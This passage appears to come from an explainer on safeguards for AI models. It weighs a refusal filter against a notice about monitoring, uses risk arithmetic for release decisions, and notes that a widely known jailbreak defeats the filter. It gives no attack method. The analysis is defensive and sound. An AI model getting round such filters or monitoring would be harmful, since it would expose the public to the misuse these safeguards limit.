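The example also shows that warnings and barriers prevent some of the same successes. The warning prevents about 2.5 successes on its own but only 0.5 more when the barrier is already in place, because most of the novices it deters would have failed anyway. Deterrence is therefore most valuable when the barrier is weak or has failed without anyone noticing. If a jailbreak becomes widely known, the barrier fails and people also stop expecting to be refused, so only the fear of getting caught still deters them.

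### Deciding without a measurement

Suppose tests show that a filter lowers the chance of success by 60% to 80%, while a visible notice about monitoring might lower the number of attempts by 0% to 50%. The remaining risk would be 10% to 40% of the original. To decide whether the model is safe enough to release, the company should use the 40% figure, which assumes the notice deters no one.

The notice may still be worth adding. If it has a one in four chance of reducing attempts by 20%, and otherwise does nothing, it lowers the expected risk by 5% and takes only a few lines of text. The company would have to weigh that benefit against any harm caused by honest scientists staying away and attackers moving to models that nobody monitors.

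Weakening the filter because the notice seems to be working would be a mistake. If the filter's reduction fell from 60% to 50%, the remaining risk would rise from 40% to 50% of the original, and the notice would have to deter a fifth of all attackers, including the dangerous ones, to make up the difference.
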